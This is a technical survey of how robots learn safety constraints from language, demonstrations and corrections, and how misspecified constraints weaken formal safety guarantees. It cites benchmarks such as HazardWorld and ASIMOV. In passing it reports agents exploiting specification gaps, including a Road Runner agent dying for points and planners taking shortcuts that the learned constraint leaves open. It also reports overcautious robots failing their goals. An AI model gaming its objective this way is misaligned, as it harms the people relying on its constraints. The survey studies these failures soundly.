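In the grid, Yang and colleagues held out 197 of the sentences for testing and changed the rewards, so that the agent lost three points for picking up a key instead of earning three. Across the two worlds, their agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. It could also obey several rules at once by adding their masks, although it had trained on one at a time.

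This test expressed familiar rules in new wording. The interpreter could not have handled a rule about broken glass, because its training worlds contained none. Yang and colleagues consider HazardWorld far from solved even without unfamiliar hazards.

### Costs from a pre-trained language model

Pretraining on a large amount of text exposes a language model to most of the ways people describe a hazard such as lava. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two pretrained language models to predict costs without a hand-written cost function.

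GPT-3.5 first condenses the user's rule into a short, plain sentence. A smaller model then converts that sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for sentences with similar meanings. At every step of the task, another program describes in words what the agent is doing, and the smaller model converts this description too. With h_c for the rule's embedding and h_o for the description's, the predicted cost is

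1 if cos(h_c, h_o) > T, and 0 otherwise

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists and T is a threshold, 0.4 in the HazardWorld grid. A high cosine means that what just happened closely resembles what the user wanted to prevent.

After a little extra training on pairs of rules, this method caught 98.0% of violations in the grid, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. Lou and colleagues also tried a layout that is all lava except for one winding path. There the agent broke its rule 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 without the condensing step. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule gave worse results, though both models are now several generations old.

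On some tasks, these agents broke fewer rules than agents trained on the true cost. Lou and colleagues suggest that the method misclassifies some risky but permitted actions as violations, so the agent keeps a larger distance from real violations.

The method still needs a good deal of hand-written knowledge. The program that describes the agent's situation fills in templates, so someone decided beforehand that stepping on lava was worth describing. That program also does the grounding, which is probably the hardest step outside a simulator.

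Similarity is also an imperfect test for a violation, because it measures whether two sentences are about the same thing. The rule "never leave the path" would probably score high against "the agent is on the path", even though that agent is obeying the rule. Rules in the form "avoid X" don't have this problem.

Lou and colleagues used 20 rules in each environment, and their main results do not separate new wordings from familiar ones.

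### Rules about a whole run

Checking a rule like "don't drive after drinking" requires knowing what someone did earlier as well as what they are doing now. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to rules like this. One network embeds the agent's entire history, and a language model embeds the rule. Training moves the two embeddings closer together when the history breaks the rule and further apart when it doesn't. The method counts a similarity above a threshold as a violation.

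They wrote more than 200 rules. The hardest require arithmetic. In one, the agent starts with 20 health points, loses 3 for one hazard and 2 for another, and must not die. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent broke its rule, for three standard training algorithms. Each run ended as soon as the agent broke its rule.

| Algorithm | Grid, true cost | Grid, predicted cost | Robot, true cost | Robot, predicted cost |
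|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 26% | 19% |
| CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% | 35% | 11% |
| FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 41% | 10% |

The predicted cost worked better than the true one mostly because it gives the agent earlier warning. The true cost arrives only when the agent breaks the rule, when the run is already over. Dong and colleagues add a component that assigns smaller costs to the steps leading up to a violation. For the rule "after you touch lava, don't step on grass", the cost rises when the agent touches the lava. Without this component, PPO-Lagrangian broke the rule in 56% of grid runs, nearly as often as with the true cost. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that the network identified violations more accurately than the programmers did.

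The true-cost agents were also weak baselines. On the robot task, two of the three algorithms broke the rules more often when trained with the true cost than an agent that ignored the rules, which broke them in only 32% of runs, compared with 88% on the grid task.

The violation detector caught 98.2% of violations, and 80.8% of its alarms were correct. Dong and colleagues randomly divided pairs of histories and rules between training and test sets, so a rule in the test could also have appeared in training with a different history. To test transfer, they moved the system, without retraining, to a new grid with a wall of lava. It committed about as few violations there as an agent trained on the true cost.

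### Filling in a form

Feng and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's existing training instead of training their system on any rules. They gave the model a description of the form and a few examples. They tested the system in 12 scenes in Habitat 3.0, a simulator of homes and other buildings, with five runs for each instruction.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Obeyed | Ran out of time | Obeyed with collision avoidance only |
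|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | Avoid the swimming pool | 100% | 10% | 25% |
| Don't pass beneath | Avoid going beneath ladders | 100% | 8% | 80% |
| Keep a distance | Stay 0.25 metres from cars | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Slow down | Move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 3% | 17% |
| Two rules at once | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 20% | 33% |
| Vague advice | Be extra careful near stairs | 100% | 40% | 0% |

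These percentages correspond to 3 violations in 110 runs. The robot more often failed by being too cautious, especially after vague advice, when it did not reach its goal in four runs out of ten. The simulated robot always knew its exact position and had perfect sensors, so the runs mainly tested the form and the filter.

Feng and colleagues tested the parsing separately by giving GPT-4o each of 12 instructions five times. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of the 60 trials and asked the user for clarification in the other 8. Asking is better than filling in the form incorrectly, because a question takes only a few seconds and a wrong form could have much worse consequences. However, 12 instructions is a small sample, and all of them could fit the form.

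In one experiment, a real robot in a cluttered office was told not to go under a standing desk. It obeyed and reached its goal, despite noisy depth readings and drift in its position estimate. With only collision avoidance, the robot tried to take the shortcut under the desk. An earlier language-based system marked too large an area as forbidden, and the robot never reached its goal.

### One safety critic for many rules

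Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, do without the form. Their filter for robot arms relies on a safety critic, a neural network that scores an action by how close the robot would come to failure if it took that action and then acted as safely as possible. The critic's input z combines the camera images, the positions of the arm's joints and the text of the rule. The filter lets action a through if

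Q(z, a) ≥ ε

where Q is the critic's score and ε is a small margin for error. Otherwise it picks the most similar action that passes the test. The same picture can get different scores under different rules, so one critic can replace a collection of separate filters.

In two of the simulated tasks, the arm had to place a block or wipe up dirt while avoiding objects named in the rule. Without the filter, it hit a forbidden object in 76% of the block runs and 84% of the wiping runs. The filter lowered these rates to 46% and 72%, but it also lowered the success rate on the block task from 100% to 40% and the share of dirt wiped from 62% to 6%.

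Inaccurate perception only partly explains the collisions. When Tabbara and colleagues gave the filter the exact positions of all the objects and an explicit code for the rule, the arm still hit forbidden objects in 46% and 48% of runs.

They then tested whether the filter followed the rule's wording or avoided every object. In each scene, the rule named one object but not another, and they steered the arm towards each in turn. A perfect filter would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

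| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the unmentioned object |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% |

The words clearly mattered for familiar objects, but for new ones, such as a moka pot, the difference in the block task shrank from 48 percentage points to 8. Tabbara and colleagues call this partial transfer, which seems generous for that task, since the arm touched the forbidden object about half the time.

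A third task gave better results. The arm had to stack colored blocks in a set order, with a new instruction such as "grasp the red cube" at each stage. It kept to the order in 80% of runs with three blocks and 64% with four, though it never finished the four-block stack. With new colors, the figures were 82% and 44%. In another test, the instruction said "cube" but the block was a cylinder, and the arm still kept to the order in 64% of runs. Tabbara and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether this is the right behavior. The user may have meant the cylinder, or may have wanted the robot to stop if there was no cube.

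During training, the simulator gave the critic a measure of how far the arm was from failure. Tabbara and colleagues had considered using vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to judge failures instead. They tested eleven of them on 500 images, half of which showed that the robot had disturbed a forbidden object. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4% of these failures, and two models classified every image as safe. The critic therefore learned from rules that programmers had already written as distances, and the text only selected which rule applied.

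### A fixed form or free text

The violation rates of the last two systems are not comparable, because an arm in a cluttered scene has a harder task than a wheeled robot that can stop within a few steps. The designs also fail in different ways.

A user can read a form before the robot moves and change 0.5 metres to 1. Engineers can add fields to the form, but only for the kinds of constraint they foresee. Feng and colleagues' form has no fields for counts or for the order of events, both of which Yang and colleagues handled five years earlier. Feng and colleagues also mention the instruction "be quiet around the bed", which their form can express only as a limit on distance or speed. A slow robot could satisfy a speed limit while beeping loudly.

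Free text has the opposite problem, because a user can type anything into the critic, but the critic has only learned to avoid certain objects or reach for certain blocks. If someone types "don't spill the soup", the filter will produce a score without indicating that the rule had no effect. Tabbara and colleagues found the same problem in robot policies that take instructions in words, where adding an explicit safety rule to the instruction can have little effect on what the policy does.

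A physical correction can supply details that are missing from the words. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, by Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), a person takes over from the robot and gives a reason, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns this into a cost for tilting the mug and a condition that applies the cost only while the robot is placing it. The system sets the threshold at the lowest cost it recorded just before the person took over, so the person doesn't have to specify how much tilt is too much. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots got 61.0% of the way through their tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. These figures measure task progress, not safety. The threshold will also be wrong if the person stepped in late.

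### Rules that a model drafts itself

In all these systems, a person states the rule. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model write the rules instead. Google DeepMind had earlier given a robot a hand-written "constitution", a list of plain-language rules included in the model's instructions, but hand-written lists tend to miss unusual dangers.

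The researchers start with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A vision-language model suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The vision-language model then invents a situation, several instructions that would be good, bad or neutral in it, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. The situation matters because grasping a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler. The researchers also generate situations from hospital reports of real injuries.

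The same process produced ASIMOV, a benchmark with about 500,000 situations and 2.9 million instructions. A model decides whether each instruction is undesirable, and the researchers compare its answers with people's. The best generated constitution produced 84.3% agreement, more than human-written constitutions or no constitution. The researchers also developed a procedure that automatically amends a constitution, often by making its rules more general. It raised one constitution's agreement rate from 68.7% to 80.6%.

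These figures rest on 1,140 human labels, a tiny part of the benchmark. An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the model rejected harmless instructions or accepted dangerous ones. And since Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both the image-based situations and their rules, any danger it missed would be absent from both. The injury reports help fill this gap because they record things that actually happened to people.

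Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend one constitution for every robot, since laws and customs differ. They see it as an advantage that people can read and change the drafted rules.

Google DeepMind has since extended the benchmark twice. ASIMOV-2.0 (2025) added videos and tests of whether a model respects a particular robot's limits. The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with the company's Gemini Robotics 2 models on July 30, 2026, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment. Google DeepMind says this version tests whether an AI agent controlling a robot refuses tasks that would break its operating limits, stops when a person comes too close, and asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous.

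### Misread instructions and missing ones

If a robot avoids the yellow sign and drives through the puddle, it has misread the cleaner's instruction. A clarifying question can fix this kind of error, since the robot can ask which object the cleaner meant. A question is much less likely to help with a hazard nobody mentioned, such as a loading dock the robot could roll off, because there is no unclear sentence to ask about.

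A pre-trained model's background knowledge can help with both, up to a point. One of Feng and colleagues' instructions, "fruits can fall from the trees", isn't a command, but GPT-4o inferred the rule behind it, and the robot obeyed that rule in every run. Background knowledge can also supply an unstated rule if most people would agree with it, such as that plates shouldn't be broken or that a soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove.

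*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark to measure the limits of this knowledge. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 read a description of a scene, they picked the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging how a proposed action would change the risk, where the top score was about 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 percentage points lower when it had to recognize the danger from a video instead of text, and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower.

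The models had more trouble with stated rules. In this test, the instructions gave a limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asked the model to point to suitable objects in a picture. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the rule. The models made the most mistakes with rules about the shape and type of the robot's gripper. Jindal and colleagues found that more reasoning before the answer and extra training on such rules both reduced errors. These models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

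The scores also exclude the hardest cases, because the researchers removed examples on which their human raters disagreed too much. This makes sense for a benchmark, but it means the results cover only dangers that most people recognize. On the removed examples, the raters may have disagreed about the true constraint, and a model can't resolve that disagreement with background knowledge.

A language model's common sense also cannot supply facts about a particular place or person. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialized work, which also requires knowledge of the field. In a home, a model may know that peanuts can kill someone with an allergy, but somebody still has to tell the robot which guest has one. A drafted list of rules can help if the host reads it, because a line about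 allergies may remind them to mention the guest's allergy.

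## How learned constraints come to be wrong

A learned constraint can be wrong because the learner is missing a fact, as when nobody tells a robot about a guest's allergy. It can also be wrong despite plenty of good data, because the learner made a false assumption about how the data arose. The learner may be unable to express the true constraint, it may have the wrong model of how people behave, what they want or how the robot moves, or it may treat several different people as one. *Constraint misspecification* means either a false assumption of this kind or the resulting mismatch between the learned and the true constraint.

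Collecting more data often doesn't correct a wrongly learned constraint. Demonstrations are ambiguous even when every assumption holds, but the true constraint is then still among the candidates. A false assumption can rule out the true constraint, and more demonstrations then make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

### Constraints the learner cannot represent

Suppose a person teaches a kitchen robot to avoid a hot pan. The pan sits on the right-hand burner in every demonstration, so the person always guides the arm round it to the left. The robot has features for the arm's position but none for temperature, so its hypothesis class can't express "avoid hot things". It instead learns the constraint that best fits the demonstrations, which is to keep to the left half of the stove.

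A robot arm might learn to avoid the right burner because a hot pan sits there, without the constraint representing where the pan is. If somebody then moves the hot pan to the left burner, the constraint lets the arm touch the pan and forbids the cold right burner. A missing feature can therefore make a constraint forbid safe actions and also permit unsafe ones in the place where the hazard has moved.

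Other moving robots cause a similar problem. Two robots that share a corridor must keep apart wherever they meet, but a learner that can only forbid fixed cells cannot express this. Each robot drives over every cell at some point, so the recordings show that every cell is allowed, and the learner finds no constraint. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (2025) uses a larger hypothesis class and treats the recordings as a game in which each agent plans its motion in response to the others.

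A missing feature can also corrupt what the robot learns about the features it does have. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an arm carrying a cup. The arm's only feature was the cup's distance from the table, and a person pushed on the arm to keep the cup upright. A standard learner treated the pushes as information about the distance and kept changing that feature's weight, so the arm's path began to oscillate. In recorded corrections from 12 people, pushes meant to correct something outside the robot's features still changed the known features enough to cause significant unintended learning.

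### Clumsy, cautious and late

A learner also needs a model of how the person behaves. For example, a person might steer a robot a metre clear of a vase when 40 centimetres would be enough. A learner that assumes the person took the shortest allowed route infers that coming within a metre is forbidden, so it wrongly rules out the space between 40 centimetres and a metre from the vase.

Clumsiness can have the same effect. When neither corridor has a cable in it, a sloppy driver with β = 0.1 takes the long corridor 45% of the time, and so takes it three times in a row in about one of every eleven sets of three trips. A learner that assumes a careful driver, with β = 1, would then calculate that the short corridor is about 590 times as likely to be closed as open.

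More recordings help here. The chance that the same driver would avoid the short corridor ten times in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, and a single trip through it is enough to show that it is allowed. More recordings don't correct for a cautious habit, because the person leaves the same wide margin every time.

If the demonstrator slips and breaks the true constraint, the learned constraint can be too permissive. A learner looking for a hard constraint has to allow everything in the recordings, so a single trip over the cable makes it wrongly permit B. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by learning a constraint that limits average cost, so a rare slip isn't enough to permit B. But the robot may then drive over the cable as often as the driver did, and the engineer has to choose the limit in advance.

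Late interventions also cause learners to classify unsafe regions as permitted. If a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and its supervisor takes a second to react, the robot travels another 1.5 metres before it stops. A learner that labels only the final state unsafe will treat those 1.5 metres as safe.

How much such errors matter depends on the model of the person. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares several models that researchers use to infer rewards. A model in which people always act optimally is highly sensitive to departures from that assumption, while one in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value tolerates moderate departures. This favors Scobee and Sastry's approach over that of Chou and colleagues, which treats demonstrations as optimal or close to it.

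The exponential model has limits too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that a very mild error in the assumed model of behavior can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. These results are about rewards and may not carry over exactly to constraints. But constraint learners use the same models of behavior, so there is little reason to expect them to be much more robust.

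### Preferences missing from the reward

Suppose again that there is no cable, but the driver likes the long corridor for its better radio signal, which is worth three points. The long route now earns −6 + 3 = −3 and the short one −4, so a driver with β = 1 takes the long route 73% of the time. A learner whose reward counts only steps can't account for this preference. After three long trips, it will infer that something in the short corridor is off limits, and it may wrongly forbid the whole corridor.

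The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Suppose there is a cable and the driver doesn't care about the signal, but the learner's reward includes the three points anyway. Three trips through the long corridor are then unsurprising even if the short corridor is open, so they favor the short corridor being closed by a factor of only 2.6 instead of 590. With a modest penalty on adding constraints, the learner would wrongly leave B permitted.

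Like Chou and colleagues, Gaurav and colleagues take the reward as given, but some methods try to learn the reward and the constraint together. In a 2023 method that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, an engineer lists the features that matter for the task. The method fits a reward to those features and attributes any expert behavior that this reward doesn't explain to the constraint. This makes the problem manageable, but any preference the engineer forgot to list becomes part of the constraint. If the list leaves out the radio signal, the method will learn a constraint against the short corridor.

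Errors in the reward can be costly, as the almost sixfold rise in violations by Zhang and colleagues' ant showed.

### A wrong model of how the robot moves

The learner uses a model of the robot's motion to work out what the demonstrator could have done instead, so an error in the model can lead to a false constraint. Suppose the recordings come from a wet track, where a car travelling at 20 metres per second has to start braking 50 metres from a tree. The learner's model assumes a dry track, where 25 metres would be enough. In the recording, the car has already slowed to about 14 metres per second by the 25-metre point, which seems unnecessary under that model. The learner may therefore infer a speed limit near trees and apply it on dry tracks too, where it forbids safe driving.

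A wrong model can also hide a real constraint. If the robot's map wrongly shows a locked door between A and B, the long corridor looks like the only way to the goal, so the robot can't infer from the driver's detour that there is a cable to avoid. When somebody corrects the map, the robot will take the short corridor and drive over the cable.

*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (Xu and Liu, 2024) shows that when a system operates in a different environment from the one it trained in, the inferred constraints can be much less reliable and the system can move unsafely. The paper's algorithm, AR-ICRL, adds an opponent whose moves represent errors in the model of the dynamics. The system's policy has to stay safe despite the opponent, and the algorithm adjusts the constraint until the resulting policies match the demonstrations.

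On the wet track, an opponent that could halve the car's braking would make the policy slow down early even if only touching the tree were forbidden. The policy would then match the recordings without a speed limit. But if the opponent is stronger than the real error, the algorithm might miss a speed limit that people wanted, because the opponent would already account for the slow driving. Xu and Liu report that the algorithm works in both discrete and continuous environments.

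*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) gives a bound on the performance a learner can lose, which grows with the total difference between the expert's and the learner's probabilities for the next state. For example, if a robot slips 5% of the time and the learner assumes 10%, the probabilities of slipping and of not slipping are each off by 0.05, so the total difference is 0.1. The bound applies to lost reward, so it doesn't limit how often the robot enters a forbidden state. Skalse and Abate, however, find that none of the standard models of behavior tolerates wrong dynamics.

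A wrong model is a separate problem from the one Qadri and colleagues describe, in which the model is right but an engineer moves the constraint to a different robot. In Yue and colleagues' tests in altered grid worlds, the learner had inferred the constraint before the dynamics changed, so those tests don't measure how much harm a wrong model does either.

### Demonstrators who differ

When demonstrators have different limits, pooling their recordings to learn one hard constraint tends to produce regions that are falsely permitted for whoever has the stricter limit. For example, if a van can pass under a low bridge but a truck can't, a single recorded trip by the van makes the learner treat the bridge as passable for both. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because if one resident wants a robot to stay 50 centimetres away and another wants 150, a fitted distance of one metre is too strict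 for the first and too lax for the second.

Liu and colleagues describe a method for this case that Qiao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It estimates which states and actions are typical of each kind of demonstrator, assigns every recording to the kind it fits best, and learns a separate constraint for each kind. Because the method infers the groups from behavior, it might group a truck driver who happened to avoid low bridges with the van drivers. An engineer who knows which vehicle each recording came from would do better to label the recordings.

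People can also share the same limits but want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, study this case with a method called MOCI. In their grid world, one simulated expert likes walking on grass and the other on rocks, and neither may enter water. The learner gets ten recordings from each, shuffled and without labels. It repeats three steps:

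1. For each recording, it estimates the probability that each type of expert produced it.
2. It adjusts each type's reward to fit the recordings that probably belong to that type.
3. It forbids unvisited tiles one at a time, as in Scobee and Sastry's method, but judges each ban by how well it explains all the recordings together.

On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's constraint had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. If every tile is either right or wrong, that is less than one wrong tile out of 25 for MOCI, about six for the version of Scobee and Sastry's method, and nine for Anwar and colleagues' method.

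Another of Shah and colleagues' tests suggests that this is weaker evidence for separating the experts than it appears. When they forced MOCI to treat all the recordings as coming from one type of expert, its error was 0.0267, against 0.0233 with two types. That difference is negligible, since results varied by more than 0.03 between runs. The one-type version still learned its reward from the recordings, whereas the older methods need to be given one. A wrong reward may therefore explain more of the older methods' errors than the mixture of experts does, though Shah and colleagues don't test this directly.

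With two types, MOCI found 95.5% of the forbidden tiles on average, and 86.9% of the tiles it forbade were actually forbidden. The tiles it wrongly forbade were ones that neither expert had any reason to visit.

The balance between false alarms and missed walls depends on the stopping threshold, as it does for Scobee and Sastry. If the threshold is too low, the learner treats even a tile the experts merely disliked as a wall. Shah and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 2 and found the fewest false alarms at 2, but that comparison doesn't count the real walls the learner missed. The engineer also has to specify the number of types in advance, which is hard when the recordings come from the public.

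### Measuring whether any hypothesis fits

No list of features will ever be complete, so it would help if a robot could detect when it doesn't understand what a person is showing it. Bobu and colleagues do this with β, which measures a person's care in Scobee and Sastry's model. Most methods fix β in advance, but theirs estimates it together with the person's objective.

Let C_θ(ξ) be the cost of trajectory ξ if the person cares about the robot's known features in the proportions θ. The robot uses Scobee and Sastry's formula with a cost in place of the reward,

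P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(−βC_θ(ξ)) / (sum of exp(−βC_θ) over possible trajectories)

and updates its belief b about both unknowns after each demonstration:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

If the demonstration is good under some θ, a high β makes it more likely, so the robot becomes confident in that θ. If it is poor under every θ, a high β only makes it less likely. For example, suppose there are two possible routes and the person takes the one that costs 2 more. The probability of this is 0.495 at β = 0.01, 0.12 at β = 1 and about two in a billion at β = 10, so the belief shifts to the lowest values. The robot raises a flag if

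for every θ, the most probable β is below a threshold ε.

Bobu and colleagues restrict θ to vectors of length one so that β can be compared across hypotheses. Without this restriction, doubling every weight in θ and halving β would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

In one test, 12 people guided a seven-jointed JACO arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop.

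| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective with high confidence in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every hypothesis |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop", with high confidence, in some demonstrations |
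| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 |

The first two rows show the method working as intended. In the last row, people didn't move the cup as the model predicted. The mathematically best motion takes the cup straight down and then along just above the table, but most people lowered it gradually.

For physical corrections, the robot has to decide within moments, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the person's push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

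β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a constant for how much people dislike effort. If a person pushes with a strength of 5 when 4.9 would have been enough, the difference in the brackets is about 1. If a strength of 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24, and β is about 24 times lower. A push this much stronger than necessary was probably meant to correct something the robot doesn't represent. The robot then learns from each correction in proportion to the probability that its features explain that correction.

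In another trial, 12 new participants each corrected the height or angle of the cup, and the robot had the relevant feature in only half the tasks. When the feature was missing, the method brought the robot significantly closer to the desired motion than a fixed β did. When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't find that the robot understood or completed the task better. This makes sense, because the method can stop the robot from learning the wrong thing but cannot supply the missing feature.

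Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with a low β could stop and ask for clarification or, when it is assisting someone at close range, dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing the correction would be unsafe near a stove. If a person pushed the arm away from a hot pan, a robot without a temperature feature couldn't explain the correction, and the arm would return to its old path.

### When a wrong constraint fits the data

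The third row of the table shows the main weakness of this kind of detection. From the new starting position, some people's paths kept the cup away from both the laptop and their bodies. "Avoid the laptop" explained these paths well, so β was high and the robot had no reason to report a problem. Other people kept the cup away from their bodies but ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence. With all 12 combined, the robot's confidence was lower than it would have been for a feature it really had, but it still favoured "avoid the laptop" as the explanation.

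The hot pan example has the same problem, but without such exceptions. The constraint "keep left" fits every demonstration as long as the pan stays on the right. Xie and colleagues' test for a wrong hypothesis class wouldn't detect this error either, because it flags a problem only when the corrections contradict every available constraint.

A larger hypothesis class can make detection harder. Bobu and colleagues note that an expressive class may always contain some hypothesis that explains a given demonstration. Constraint learning is an extreme case, since a learner that can forbid any set of cells can explain any detour by forbidding all the shorter routes. Bobu and colleagues tested a much smaller class, weights on three features, and inferred preferences rather than bans. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for a neural network that can represent a forbidden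 region of any shape.

Low confidence is also hard to interpret. Bobu and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. More demonstrations can help if the person is merely inconsistent, as they did when people lowered the cup gradually. But if everyone shares a habit that the model doesn't expect, confidence may stay low even though no feature is missing.

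The best remedy is more varied data. One demonstration with the hot pan on the left burner would contradict the rule "keep left". An engineer who suspected that heat mattered could request that demonstration. Rearranging the kitchen at random between demonstrations might also reveal the error, even if nobody knew which feature was missing.

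## How an error in the constraint undercuts a safety guarantee

Suppose an engineer puts a safety filter on the kitchen robot that learned to keep to the left half of the stove, and proves that the filter never lets the arm cross to the right. If somebody then moves the hot pan to the left burner, the arm can touch it even though the proof still holds. The engineer has proved that the robot obeys the filter's constraint, but not that the constraint is right.

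### What the guarantee covers

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, give a typical guarantee. Their filter sits between a learning algorithm and a machine whose motion the engineer can predict only roughly. At every step, the filter looks for a backup plan that starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one, obeys the constraints, and ends in a set of states where engineers already know how to keep the machine safe. If it can't find a new plan, it continues with the last one. The machine operates safely, by their definition, if

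P(the state stays in X and the action stays in U at every step) ≥ p

where X contains the allowed states, U contains the allowed actions, and the engineer chooses p. The probability is there because the model of the machine's motion is uncertain. There is no uncertainty about X, which the engineer supplies before the filter does anything.

Now suppose that X comes from a learned constraint, and write δ for 1 − p. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot stays inside the set that the learned constraint allows. We want to know how likely it is to break the true constraint, which can happen in two ways:

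- The robot leaves the set that the learned constraint allows. This has a probability of at most δ.
- The robot stays inside that set for the whole run but visits a state that the true constraint forbids. That state lies in the falsely permitted region.

Adding the two gives

P(true violation) ≤ δ + q

where q is the probability that the robot enters the falsely permitted region while obeying the learned constraint.

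If δ is 0.001 and q is 0.05, the robot breaks the true constraint in at most 5.1% of runs. Making δ a hundred times smaller lowers this limit only to 5.001%. The real risk can't be lower than q, because every run that counts towards q breaks the true constraint.

*Physical AI* defines safety as keeping risks within stated limits, and a small δ keeps them within the limits in the learned constraint. If q is large, the robot is still taking risks that the learned constraint leaves out.

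### Why accuracy on the training data is not enough

The accuracy of the learned constraint is not enough to estimate q. Suppose the constraint classifies 99.9% of a building's floor correctly and wrongly permits the other 0.1%. If that 0.1% is a strip across the shortest route to the goal, a robot that takes the shortest route crosses it on every run, and q is 1. If no errand takes the robot near the strip, q is 0, although the accuracy is still 99.9%.

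So q depends on where the deployed robot goes, while the learner's data come from where the demonstrator went. Training the robot to earn more reward can widen the difference. People rarely bother to forbid actions that nobody would gain from, so forbidden states often lie on shortcuts. If a shortcut only becomes worthwhile after the demonstrations, because the task or the building has changed, the learner has no evidence that it is forbidden, and a good planner will take it. The Road Runner agent found a gap of this kind in the Blocker because dying there earned it points.

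*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) relates this problem to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A rule that stands in for "harm" may match people's judgments in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimizes against it. The paper concludes that a safety specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that plans well.

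They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that a robot that already obeys its constraint gains nothing by trying to obey it more. This helps, but the robot still optimizes for the task reward, and the fastest way to get it may be unsafe behavior that the constraint fails to forbid.

### A valid proof and a damaged cable

The learner couldn't tell from recordings of the long corridor which cell of the short one was off limits. Suppose it chose A, but the cable lies on B. The robot still takes the long corridor on the original trip, so q is 0.

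Later, somebody opens a door in the wall beside B. It leads to a storeroom whose only other door opens onto the start. The robot has to carry a parcel from the storeroom to the goal and can choose between two routes:

| Route from the storeroom | Steps | Breaks the learned constraint? | Breaks the true constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New door, B, C, goal | 3 | No | Yes |
| Old door, start, long corridor, goal | 7 | No | No |

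The engineer adds the new door to the map, and the planner picks the three-step route. A verifier then checks every cell on that route against the learned constraint. Because the map is exact and the robot moves exactly as commanded, the verifier can certify the route with δ = 0, even though the robot drives over the cable on every trip.

The bound is still correct, but it is now P(true violation) ≤ 0 + 1, which gives no protection. Opening the door raised q from 0 to 1, even though the constraint, the data and the method of proof stayed the same. If the learner had forbidden all three cells, the robot would have taken the long way round.

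### A barrier function trained on a learned constraint

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) build a safety filter on a constraint learned from demonstrations. Their method is meant for rules such as "don't tailgate", which a good driver can demonstrate more easily than an engineer can define.

Their filter uses a control barrier function, B(x), which gives each state x a number. The robot should stay where B(x) ≥ 0. At every moment, the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

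(rate of change of B) + α(B) ≥ 0

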